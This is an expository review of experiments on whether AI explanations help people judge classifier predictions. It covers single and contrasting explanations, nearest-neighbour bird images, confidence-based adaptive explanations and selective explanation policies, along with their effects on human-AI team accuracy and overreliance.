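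Participants had to pass a short test before they started, and 84% passed for the reviews but only 35% for the LSAT. After each question, they learned whether they had answered correctly. For the reviews, they earned $0.05 per correct answer, plus $0.50 if they exceeded 90% accuracy or $1.00 if they exceeded 95%. Someone who copied the AI would have scored 84% and earned no bonus. For the LSAT, they earned $0.30 per correct answer, with bonuses of $1, $2 and $3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%. Copying the AI would have produced a score of 65% and earned the $2 bonus, so participants had less incentive to think independently.

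### Accuracy with one explanation and with two

Every group with AI help was more accurate on average than both the AI and the people who worked alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence. The same display raised accuracy by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT, in relative terms.

Explanations did not significantly improve on this in any task. In the table, a positive *z* means that the explain-top-1 group was more accurate than its comparison group.

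| Task | Explain-top-1 against confidence only | Explain-top-1 against explain-top-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | *z* = −1.18, *p* = 0.24 | *z* = 0.85, *p* = 0.40 |
| Book reviews | *z* = 1.23, *p* = 0.22 | *z* = 0.81, *p* = 0.42 |
| LSAT | *z* = 0.43, *p* = 0.64 | *z* = 0.42, *p* = 0.68 |

The null result on the beer reviews is fairly precise, which matters because an experiment can also find no effect when it is too small to detect one. Accuracy averaged 88% with explain-top-1 and 89% with confidence only, and participants' scores typically varied by five or six points around those averages. With about 95 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.5 points worse with the explanation to 0.6 points better. The explanation is therefore unlikely to improve accuracy on these reviews by even one point.

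The published tests don't compare explain-top-2 directly with confidence only. If all three groups had similar sizes and spreads, combining the two beer-review results gives a *z* of about −2.0 in favour of confidence only (*p* = 0.04), which would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The same calculation gives values near zero for the other tasks. So explain-top-2 may have done slightly worse than confidence only on beer reviews, and these results don't suggest that it did better on any task.

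As in the pilot, explain-top-1 seemed to help on beer reviews and the LSAT when the AI was right and to hurt when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, accuracy was 5% higher with explain-top-1 than with confidence only. When the AI was less confident, people agreed with it less if they saw two explanations than if they saw one.

Bansal and colleagues give no test statistics for these split results, so they are suggestive at best. The results also depend on very few questions. A five-point difference across eight book reviews is less than half a review per person. This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's general claim that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, although many later experiments have found the same effect.

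*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the same data to distinguish two sources of lost accuracy. People can follow the AI too often or too rarely overall (reliance loss), or follow it about the right amount but on the wrong cases (discrimination loss). The analysis confirms that participants followed the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. If the second explanation in explain-top-2 only made people more sceptical, it would therefore address the smaller problem. To improve accuracy much, it would have to help them tell which recommendations were wrong.

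### Ratings and reported strategies

Participants' opinions of the displays did not match how accurate they were when using them. On the LSAT, 66% of participants with explain-top-2 said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. On the reviews, participants gave the explain-top-2 highlights particularly low ratings. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance or test them for significance.

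Bansal and colleagues also asked participants how they had used the AI, and sorted 405 of the descriptions into four strategies:

| Strategy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Looked at the AI's answer first, then judged for themselves | 47% |
| Decided first, then checked against the AI | 25% |
| Mostly ignored the AI | 22% |
| Mostly followed the AI | 6% |

Few people used the explanations to check the AI. Of those who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to judge whether the AI's reasoning was sound. More people (9%) used the highlights to read faster. This is risky with explain-top-1, because a hurried reader who follows the highlights skips the evidence against the top prediction.

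The AI's confidence seems to have mattered more to people than the explanations. About the same proportion mentioned it whether or not they also saw explanations, and 24 people said they distrusted the AI when its confidence was below some cut-off. One accepted its answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. In a two-class task, people can already tell from a low confidence score that the other answer is plausible, which is much of what a second explanation is meant to show.

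### Possible reasons for the null result

One explanation the researchers offer is that people and the AI made too many of the same mistakes. The highest accuracy a pair could reach by always choosing the right partner is

Ceiling = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is people's unaided accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, the ceiling is 98.4% if people can answer 90% of its failures, and 92% if they can answer only half. Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore be very different partners.

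On beer reviews, people working alone did worse on the questions the AI got right than on those it got wrong, so each could correct the other. On book reviews, people and the AI tended to struggle with the same questions. This difference fits the smaller benefit of AI help on book reviews, but it does not explain why explanations added nothing on beer reviews.

There was also room to improve in every task. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares the teams' accuracy, pooled across the different displays, with this ceiling. Teams achieved 38% of the possible gain over the better partner on book reviews, 36% on beer reviews and 21% on the LSAT. Better explanations could have helped people achieve more of it. For both kinds of review, the same analysis finds that the teams' advantage would extend beyond the particular questions used. It does not find this for the LSAT, so even the benefit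 of AI help is uncertain there.

Anchoring is another possible reason. Participants always saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and on the reviews the AI's highlights covered the text they had to judge. They were more likely to use the AI as a starting point on the reviews and as a final check on the LSAT, where its advice appeared in a separate panel. But explanations did not help on the LSAT either. Anchoring could explain why all the groups stayed so far below the ceiling, but it can't alone explain why the groups with explanations did no better than the confidence-only group, since that group also saw the AI's answer first.

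The experiment did not vary when the AI's answer appeared, so it cannot measure how much anchoring mattered. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the beer and book data along with other experiments, and argues instead for having the person and the AI judge independently and combining their answers with a rule. This removes the anchor, but people can't use the AI's explanation when they decide. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the AI's answer only after the person has given one, and acknowledge that this would slow people down.

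On the LSAT, people who rightly rejected the AI's answer still had to choose among three other options. The reviews had only two possible answers, so people just had to know when to disagree with the AI.

Poor explanations may account for some of the result, since pilot participants had complained about them. However, accuracy did not significantly improve when the researchers used human-chosen highlights in the adaptive display. They concluded that explanations should inform people instead of just convincing them, and proposed, among other ideas, an AI that plays devil's advocate. More persuasive wording does not seem to be a solution, since agreement with the AI appeared to level off or fall in Marusich and colleagues' experiment when LLM explanations became extremely persuasive.

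### Whether a second explanation helps people check

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the Bansal study, argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2022) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They argue that it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached that answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way from the entrance to the exit and draws the path. A person might need several minutes to find a path herself, but she can check the AI's path in seconds by following it. If it passes through a wall, she knows not to rely on it. She then has to solve only the mazes where the AI's path fails. This can produce complementary performance even if the AI is less accurate than she is. The check can't show that a maze has no solution, because a valid path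 may exist even when the AI's path is invalid.

Highlighted words in a review, by contrast, do not let people check the AI's answer without reading the rest, because a highlighted sentence may be favourable while the review as a whole is not. Checking the answer therefore takes about as long as judging the review unaided, which took people less than 20 seconds. The highlights can also be wrong when the answer is right, so someone who notices that "Marvin" (the researchers' name for their AI) has highlighted an irrelevant word may reject a correct prediction.

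Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that explanations helped people and AI achieve complementary performance in only five, including maze solving and trivia questions, and that the explanations in all five allowed verification. In Bansal and colleagues' study, teams also outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, but Fok and Weld do not credit the explanations, because people did as well when they saw only the AI's confidence. The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld classified the tasks, and it is easier to see that an explanation was checkable after learning that it helped. A stronger test would be to classify the explanations before running the experiments.

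A second explanation could help a person verify the AI's answer when the task is to compare answers. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must say which exit is closest. If it draws only the path to its chosen exit, the person can confirm that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. If it draws the shortest path to each exit, the person can compare their lengths. Fok and Weld predict that showing all three paths would produce complementary performance and that showing only one would not, but they did not test this.

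Even in this example, the person has to trust part of the explanation. She can see that each path is valid, but not that it is the shortest one to its exit. If the AI has missed a shortcut that makes the second exit the closest, all three drawings will support its wrong answer. By comparing the paths, she can catch a bad choice among correctly drawn ones, but not errors in the paths themselves. She also needs to see all three, because with only the top two, the closest exit might be the one without a path.

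The LSAT display explained two of the four options, so when neither was correct, participants saw two arguments for wrong answers. When one was correct, they could compare a sound argument with an unsound one, but only if they could tell which was which. The arguments were at most two sentences long, and the researchers had written the wrong ones to match the right ones in style, so they may have given participants little to check. Only 2% of the LSAT participants who mentioned using explanations described using them to validate the AI's decision.

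For the reviews, the second set of highlights could direct a reader to the bad ending that she would otherwise have skipped. But it did not show her how to weigh that ending against the praise before it, which was the judgement she had to make. Bansal and colleagues had also chosen unambiguous reviews, so that each had a clear correct answer. That probably removed many of the reviews with strong evidence on both sides, where a second explanation would have added the most.

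The content of explanations may matter as well as their number. A single LLM explanation helped the LSAT participants in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, while Bansal and colleagues' participants did not measurably benefit from one or two short arguments. The experiments differed in their AIs, questions and baselines, so the comparison is loose. But if the LLM explained its reasoning in more detail, its mistakes would have been easier to find. Adding a second argument as brief and polished as the first does not make mistakes easier to find in the same way.

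## Showing example images from several likely classes

A classifier that labels a rash "atopic dermatitis" could support its answer by showing the few training images most like the new photograph, instead of using words or highlights. This is called explanation by example, and anyone can compare pictures without knowing how the model works. But if every picture shows atopic dermatitis, the doctor can't see that pityriasis rosea looks much the same. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with photographs of birds, because many species look alike and few people can name them.

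### Why images from one class can mislead

Before a neural network labels a photograph, it converts the photograph into a long list of numbers that describes what it has detected. A program can compare these lists to find a new photograph's nearest neighbours, which are the photographs with the most similar lists. Because the network also bases its label on this list, a bird that it mistakes for another species will often have close neighbours in that species. The neighbours shown to support a label can therefore look convincing even when the label is wrong.

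*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) measured the effect with an accept-or-reject task. Participants saw a photograph of a bird with the AI's label and confidence, then said whether the label was correct. Half of the AI's predictions were right, so accepting every label would score 50%. One group of about 60 people saw no explanation. Another saw up to five nearest neighbours, all from the predicted species.

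The group with neighbours accepted 81.5% of all predictions and about 67% of the wrong ones, compared with 59% of the wrong ones in the group without neighbours. (A later paper by some of the same researchers gives 81.5% as the share of wrong predictions accepted, but the figure in the original table covers both right and wrong ones.) One common mistake was accepting "Caspian tern" for an elegant tern. Both are pale seabirds with a black cap, but the elegant tern has a thinner bill.

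Judging by the overall figures, the neighbours also seem to have raised acceptance of correct predictions, from 90% to about 96%, so total accuracy was nearly the same with neighbours (64.8%) as without (65.5%). The two groups worked with different classifiers and different photographs, so the neighbours may not account for the whole difference.

A third display drew boxes around matching parts of the new photograph and its neighbours. People who saw it rejected 53.5% of wrong predictions, the most of any group, but accepted only 86.0% of correct ones. In one case, all four people who saw plain neighbours accepted a wrong label, while all three who saw the boxes rejected it. The researchers suggest the boxes helped partly because the pictures shown with them were more varied and gave people more evidence against the label.

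### One image for each likely class

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, added variety by taking the pictures from different species. Their method, probable-class nearest neighbours (PCNN), has three steps:

1. The program takes the classifier's top *K* species.
2. Within each of these species, it finds the training image closest to the new photograph.
3. It shows these *K* images, one per species, beside the new photograph.

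In the researchers' example, the AI wrongly labels another species of tern as a Caspian tern. If the user sees five pictures of Caspian terns, all of them resemble the bird, and a user who doesn't know that other terns look similar has little reason to doubt the label. With PCNN, one of the five pictures shows a Caspian tern and the other four show the next most likely species, so the user can compare them and look for the best match.

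When the number of pictures is fixed, showing more classes leaves fewer pictures of each. One picture can't show how much a species varies with age, season or camera angle, so a user may reject a correct label because the only example of that species happens to look different from the image being identified.

### Testing PCNN on people

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers without bird expertise from their own institution. In an accept-or-reject task, 33 people saw five images from the top species and 27 saw one image from each of the top five. Each person judged 30 photographs, drawn from a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Sample screens show the AI's confidence in its own label but not in the other species.

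| | Five images from the top species | One image from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 77.7% | 50.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The ten-point improvement in accuracy is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The random draw slightly inflated it by giving the first group more wrong predictions (53% of its cases, against 50%). With an even mix, the scores would have been 56.6% and 64.5%, a difference of about eight points.

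PCNN users accepted fewer predictions, both right and wrong, so part of the improvement could be general scepticism. Signal detection theory can help estimate how much. In its standard model, each label gives a person an impression of how well it fits, and she accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Impressions follow two bell curves, one for right labels and one with a lower average for wrong labels. The further apart the curves are, the better she can tell right from wrong. Based on the group averages, the curves were 0.58 standard deviations apart with images from the top species and 0.82 apart with PCNN.

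With PCNN, people's acceptance of wrong predictions fell to 50.7% and their acceptance of right ones fell to 79.8%. If PCNN had only made people more sceptical, the same fall for right predictions would have come with a fall to about 60% for wrong ones. By this estimate, roughly two thirds of the fall in overreliance came from general scepticism and one third from better judgement. The calculation is crude because it treats each group as one person, but it suggests that the extra classes helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

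Even so, the display may not be worth using. Accuracy rose by 27.0 points where the AI was wrong and fell by 11.2 points where it was right, so PCNN improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right on 88.59% of the full set of test photographs. At that rate, if people behaved as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would fall from 83.2% with images from the top species to 76.3% with PCNN. Someone who accepted every label would score 88.6%. People might become less sceptical if they rarely saw the AI make a mistake, so the actual fall could be smaller.

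The experiment also had no group that saw the label and confidence without pictures. In the 2022 study, such a group scored 65.5%, about the same as the PCNN users. The two studies used different participants, photographs and classifiers, and the 2022 participants had to pass a test first and saw six pictures of the predicted species before each question. Still, PCNN's main effect may have been to undo the harm from showing five look-alikes of one species.

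Participants also never had to name the bird, so someone who rightly rejected "Caspian tern" earned full credit without knowing the correct species. PCNN might be more useful for choosing among species, since it shows pictures of alternatives, but this experiment didn't test whether people would pick the right one.

### Using the same images to correct the AI

The researchers also used PCNN images to improve the AI's predictions without human involvement. They trained a second network, the comparator, to judge whether two photographs show the same species. For each of the classifier's ten most likely species, the comparator gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the new photograph matches the nearest training image of that species. The program multiplies this score by the classifier's probability for the species and re-ranks the ten species by the result.

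In one case, the classifier mistook a lazuli bunting for an indigo bunting. Its first three guesses were:

| Species | Classifier's probability | Comparator's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Re-ranking moved the correct species from third place to first. Across the bird photographs, it raised the AI's accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%. The improvement was smaller for car models (89.73% to 91.06%) and dog breeds (85.82% to 86.31%).

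The original classifier had the correct species among its top two guesses for 93.1% of the bird photographs and among its top five for 97.5%. When its first guess was wrong, the second was right about half the time, and one of the next four was right about 82% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise which one.

Resemblance alone is a poor guide to a bird's species. When the researchers chose among the ten species using a standard measure of similarity between the classifier's lists of numbers, accuracy fell to 60.2%. The trained comparator achieved 87.7% without using the classifier's probabilities. It was trained on about 114,000 pairs of photographs, roughly half of which showed similar-looking birds of different species. Training on randomly chosen species, which are easier to tell apart, produced a less useful comparator. Participants in the human study had no comparable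 practice, which may be one reason the pictures helped them less. A short lesson on easily confused species might help, though the study did not test this.

### Comparing explanations for four classes

In an earlier project, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked people to choose among several classes. HIVE is a set of tests for visual explanations, which the researchers used in 19 studies of 50 people each. It includes both an accept-or-reject task, which they call "agreement", and a four-way choice, which they call "distinction". (The PCNN paper uses "distinction" for accepting or rejecting one label.)

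In the four-way task, people saw four predictions for one photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to use the explanations. Some explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the photograph that most support a given class. Others matched parts of the photograph to small patches of training images. None showed whole neighbouring images as PCNN does.

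With heatmaps from a program called GradCAM, people chose the correct bird species from four options 71.2% of the time when the model's best guess was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. The correct species was always among the options, so random guessing would have given 25%. With a second heatmap method, people chose correctly 45.6% of the time when the model's best guess was right and 32.0% of the time when it was wrong.

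The researchers also asked people which species the model had chosen. With GradCAM, participants identified the model's wrong choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they found the correct species. The heatmaps thus seem to have been better at showing people which species the model had chosen than which was correct. PCNN images have an advantage here because they show what the other species look like, which is evidence the new photograph doesn't contain.

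People were also too trusting in HIVE's single-prediction task. They believed 53.6% to 67.2% of wrong bird predictions and 66.0% to 75.6% of right ones, depending on the method. These rates come from separate groups doing a different task, so they can't show how much a four-way display would reduce overreliance.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE*'s tests for sorting image patches by class and hiding the strength of each match, although many patch-based models don't work this way. This objection matters more for judging whether people understand a model than for judging whether a particular display helps them choose correctly. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) later adapted both *HIVE* tasks for a pilot in which 33 people compared four ways of explaining bird classifications.

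### Later experiments with example images

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to name the birds in 12 photographs. Everyone had a reference picture of each species. Participants first answered on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12. One group saw only the AI's suggestion, and another also saw the two most similar training images, without labels.

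| | Suggestion only | With two similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the suggestion | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| Accuracy after the suggestion | 66.9% | 65.4% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 88.8% | 79.3% |

The images made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups. Another group saw similar images with the important areas highlighted and kept only 72.7% of its right answers when the AI was wrong. Together, the two groups with images kept significantly fewer right answers than the group without explanations. The analysis was exploratory, so the exact differences need confirmation.

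The reference pictures showed everyone the alternatives, much as PCNN does, but the similar images still misled people. This may be because the reference pictures were the same for every photograph. PCNN instead chooses the picture of each species that best matches the new bird, which makes each alternative as persuasive as possible. No group in Casolin and colleagues' experiment saw a display like this.

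Another design changes which images represent a class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen to be more representative of their class. With the representative images, non-experts' rate of true judgements about the AI's predictions was 0.70 rather than 0.65, their rate of false judgements was 0.17 rather than 0.21, and they took 12.9 seconds per judgement rather than 15.7. PCNN always uses the closest image, which may be an unusual member of its species.

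## Switching between one and two explanations by confidence

A second explanation does harm when it leads someone to reject a correct prediction. In a pilot on beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues saw signs that explaining two classes helped more than explaining one when the classifier was wrong, but not when it was right. A designer can't know in advance which predictions are wrong, but mistakes are more common when a model's confidence is low. The researchers therefore designed adaptive explanation, which explains one class when confidence is high and two when it is low.

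### The rule and the case for it

For the reviews, the method takes four steps:

1. Calibrate the classifier's confidence on reviews that it did not train on. Bansal and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the accuracy observed around that score while keeping the scores in order.
2. Set a threshold. They used the median confidence, which was 89.2% for beer reviews and 88.9% for book reviews.
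3. When confidence is above the threshold, highlight only the words that support the predicted class.
4. When confidence is below the threshold, also highlight the words that support the other class, in a second colour.

The classifier's confidence for the beer review with "refreshing", "smooth" and "watery" is 62%, so the reader would see all three words highlighted. If the classifier had labelled the review positive with 95% confidence, the display would highlight only the favourable words. The display shows the prediction and its confidence in both cases.

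A median threshold splits the 50 reviews into a confident half and a doubtful half of 25 each. The AI's mistakes fell the same way for both kinds of review:

| | Confident half | Doubtful half | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| AI wrong | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| AI accuracy | 96% | 72% | 84% |
| Gain when wrong must exceed | 24 × loss when right | about 2.6 × loss when right | 5.25 × loss when right |

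Suppose a second explanation raises people's accuracy by eight percentage points where the AI is wrong and lowers it by two points where the AI is right. If it appears on all 50 reviews, people gain an average of 0.64 correct answers on the AI's eight mistakes and lose 0.84 on the other 42 reviews, for a net loss of 0.20. If it appears only on the 25 reviews where the AI is least confident, they gain 0.56 and lose 0.36, for a net gain of 0.20. The result improves because the display omits the second explanation from 24 reviews where the AI is right and only one where it is wrong.

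The net benefit in this example is 0.2 more correct answers out of 50, or 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two groups in the beer experiment was about 0.8 points, so the experiment was too small to reliably detect a benefit unless it was much larger than this.

### Choosing the threshold

The median is convenient, but it isn't necessarily the best threshold. If confidence *c* is well calibrated, a second explanation has a (1 − *c*) chance of appearing beside a wrong prediction and a *c* chance of appearing beside a right one. With a gain of *G* points in wrong cases and a loss of *L* points in right ones, it is worth showing when

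(1 − *c*)*G* > *cL*, or *c* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

In the example above, *G* is four times *L*, so the threshold should be 80%. A threshold of 89.2% is right only if *G* is about 8.3 times *L*. A designer therefore needs to measure the effects of a second explanation before setting a threshold. The calculation assumes that these effects are the same at every level of confidence, which may not be true. Bansal and colleagues left the search for a better threshold to future work.

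A median threshold also triggers a second explanation in half of all cases, however accurate the model is. Suppose a classifier is right 97% of the time and all its mistakes fall in the low-confidence half. It is still right on 94% of that half, so *G* would have to be about 16 times *L* for the second explanation to break even.

Any single cut-off also treats nearly identical cases differently. In an experiment on predicting salaries, *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) counted predictions at 65% confidence or below as low-confidence, set the threshold for high confidence at 80%, and excluded the cases in between as ambiguous. A working system can't exclude cases, but it could use a third display for the ambiguous ones.

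Calibration alone doesn't make a threshold useful. A classifier that is right 84% of the time and reports 84% confidence for every review is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its mistakes from its correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls the ability to separate them metacognitive sensitivity. Its mathematical model predicts that a less accurate AI can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and an experiment on perceptual judgements found such cases. The review classifiers did well on this measure, since seven of their eight mistakes had below-median confidence.

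### When the rule matches a prediction set

With two classes, adaptive explanation is the same as explaining every label in a prediction set. The classifier gives its top class a probability of *p* and the other class 1 − *p*. The display adds the other class when *p* is below the threshold *t*, or equivalently when 1 − *p* is above 1 − *t*. At a threshold of 89.2%, the display therefore explains every class with a probability above 10.8%. Conformal prediction also forms its sets by keeping every label above a fixed probability.

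Bansal and colleagues chose the cut-off so that half the reviews would get a second explanation, whereas conformal prediction sets it so that the prediction set contains the true answer at a target rate. The explained classes included the true one for 49 of the 50 reviews (98%), all except the one the model confidently misclassified.

Suppose a designer used these 50 reviews to set a conformal threshold with a 10% error rate. The threshold would be the 46th-lowest score (51 × 0.9, rounded up). The 42 correct predictions have the lowest scores and the seven doubtful mistakes come next, so the threshold would be the score of the fourth doubtful mistake. The remaining three, which have higher confidence, would get only one explanation, which is consistent with the 90% target coverage rate. The median rule, in contrast, explains both classes for all seven.

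With more than two classes, the methods can give different results. Suppose a skin classifier assigns a probability of 85% to atopic dermatitis and 5% to each of three other diagnoses. Under the adaptive rule with a threshold of 89.2%, the doctor would also see an explanation for one of those three, even though the classifier rates them equally likely. A set that keeps labels above 10.8% would contain only atopic dermatitis.

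### Less agreement but no gain in accuracy

In the main experiment, the rule seems to have changed behaviour as intended. When confidence was below the threshold, people given adaptive explanations agreed with the AI less than people who saw only one explanation. On beer reviews, adaptive explanation also appeared to improve on explain-top-1 when the AI was wrong and on explain-top-2 when it was right. These effects were smaller in the other tasks, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

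Accuracy did not improve significantly in any task. In the table, a positive *z* means that the display named first did better.

| Comparison | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive against confidence only | *z* = −1.02, *p* = 0.31 | *z* = 1.08, *p* = 0.28 | *z* = 0.16, *p* = 0.87 |
| Adaptive with human-chosen highlights against adaptive with LIME's highlights | *z* = 1.31, *p* = 0.19 | *z* = −0.78, *p* = 0.43 | Not tested |

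The researchers used human-chosen highlights to test whether poor explanations were limiting the method. One of them picked a short, convincing phrase for each class in every review. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's highlights, and on book reviews the figures were 50% and 40%. But the human-chosen highlights did not lead to better decisions.

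Bansal and colleagues meant the human-made explanations to represent the best quality an AI could reach, but that assumption now looks doubtful for the LSAT. Cohen and colleagues reused the written arguments from that study. People were right 55.5% of the time with those arguments, 72.5% with explanations from ChatGPT-5, and 48.5% with the prediction alone. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference between the two kinds of explanation was significant. An adaptive display might do better on such questions with current LLM explanations, though Cohen and colleagues did not test one.

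### Confident mistakes and unhelpful doubt

One of two reasons Bansal and colleagues suggest for the null result is that people also had to catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes. Adaptive explanation makes this harder than explain-top-2 does, because it leaves out the evidence against the prediction when the AI's confidence is high.

On the reviews, however, only one of the 50 predictions was a confident mistake, so catching it would have raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. People who saw explanations or confidence figures on beer reviews typically got five or six wrong. Confident mistakes could matter much more with other models. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so a confidence threshold would have missed many of them.

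The other reason is that doubting the AI doesn't tell people what the right answer is. In the doubtful half, the AI was still right on 18 of 25 reviews. Suppose a second explanation made people reject another 10% of these predictions, whether they were right or wrong. They would lose 1.8 correct answers and gain 0.7, which would lower overall accuracy by 2.2 points. On a two-class task, people break even only if at least half of the extra predictions they reject are wrong, but just 28% of the predictions in the doubtful half are wrong.

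*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar problem in earlier research, where confidence displays did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. A confidence threshold can direct people's effort to the hard cases, but this helps only if they can solve some that the AI can't.

Adaptive explanation may also have duplicated what some participants were already doing, which was setting their own confidence cut-offs for trusting the AI. These cut-offs averaged 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews, close to the thresholds in the display. However, people don't always use confidence this way. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

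### Other responses to low confidence

Later designs use different measures of doubt. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes always showing the prediction and adding a yellow flag when its entropy falls within a chosen range. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The paper assumes that decision-makers have had training in what the flag means and that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

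Another measure is the gap between the top two probabilities. With two classes, the gap and the entropy rank cases in the same order as confidence does, so a cut-off on one can reproduce a cut-off on another. With more classes, the rankings can differ. A classifier might give its best guess 46% in two cases, but give the runner-up 38% in the first and three alternatives 18% each in the second. The gap is then eight points in the first case and 28 in the second. There is more reason to show a particular second answer when the gap is small.

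Cohen and colleagues applied a gap rule to their visual pattern puzzles, using the AI's answer when the gap was above a threshold and the person's answer otherwise. They tested the rule on answers they had already collected from 20 people who saw the AI's probabilities for every option.

| | People with the AI's probabilities | Same answers after the gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 75.8% | 95.0% |
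| Correct when the AI was wrong | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Overall accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

The AI alone was right on 60% of the puzzles. The rule raised accuracy by stopping people from overruling correct, confident predictions, but it also meant accepting some confident mistakes. It also takes the decision away from the person in those cases, which may be unacceptable in a clinic. The improvement needs to be confirmed in a new test, because the researchers devised the rule afterwards and had no separate group use it.

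A system could also explain why it is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared this with explaining the AI's verdict and with giving no explanation, in an experiment with about 200 people. Participants' average confidence in their decisions did not differ significantly (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7), and neither did their self-reported reliance. They were, however, more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

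### Comparing the AI's chances with the person's

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, criticise rules that consider only the AI's confidence, because someone who would be right 80% of the time on similar cases has reason to doubt a prediction made with 65% confidence, while someone who would be right half the time does not. The paper's method instead estimates how likely each person is to be right on each case.

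Participants used details such as education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. A program turned these judgements into if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For a new case, the program applied the rules to similar past cases with known answers and calculated how often the rules were right, giving more weight to the closest cases.

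In one design, the program then compared this estimate with the AI's confidence. If the person seemed more likely to be right, she answered first and could revise her answer after seeing the AI's advice. If the AI seemed more likely to be right, she saw its advice at once. The AI was right 70% of the time, and the researchers analysed data from 289 people. Accuracy was 76.7% with this design, 72.0% for people who always saw the AI's advice and confidence, and 72.1% for people working alone. The improvement over always showing the AI's advice and confidence was statistically significant (*p* = 0.027).

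The benefit came from cases where the AI was wrong. People followed wrong advice less often than with the confidence display, with no significant difference in how often they followed correct advice. They also did better when the AI was wrong with more than 70% confidence, cases that a confidence threshold would not have flagged.

It is less clear whether the program's estimates caused the improvement. No group answered first in every case or in randomly chosen cases, so some of the benefit may have come from answering before seeing the advice. However, accuracy was also 75.8% in a group that saw the two estimates side by side with no change in the order. That improvement over the confidence display was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.078). The estimates were also rough. In a preliminary test with 30 people, they identified 76.4% of the cases where only the person or only the AI was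 right, compared with 66.7% for the AI's confidence alone. Participants had to judge 20 cases without help before the system could estimate anything, which may be too much to ask of occasional users.

### Learning which explanation to show

A designer can have a program learn from results what to show, instead of setting a threshold. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) tested this in *Learning to Explain Selectively* using Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear a question one word at a time and interrupt when they think they know the answer. The AI's best guess was always visible. The program could add the AI's top five guesses with their confidence, similar past questions, highlighted words, or a signal to answer now. The signal appeared when the gap between the top two guesses was above a threshold. These options made 20 combinations.

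Choosing among the combinations is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a program must balance using the option that has worked best so far against trying others that might work better. Before each question, the program used the question, the AI's confidence and the player's record to estimate the score the player would get with each combination. It added a bonus to combinations it had little information about, chose the one with the highest total, and updated its estimates after the player answered.

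Twenty trivia experts played 144 questions against one another, and 20 crowdworkers played 60 questions on their own. Earlier correct answers earned more points, with 0.3 for an answer halfway through a question and 0.05 for one at the end. Selective explanations produced the highest average score of any display, ahead of showing everything, choosing at random, or showing only the signal. With selective explanations, experts outscored the AI playing alone, while crowdworkers only matched it and did only slightly better than with all the explanations at once. These results are promising, but the 20 crowdworkers were split across five displays, so each display had only about four users.

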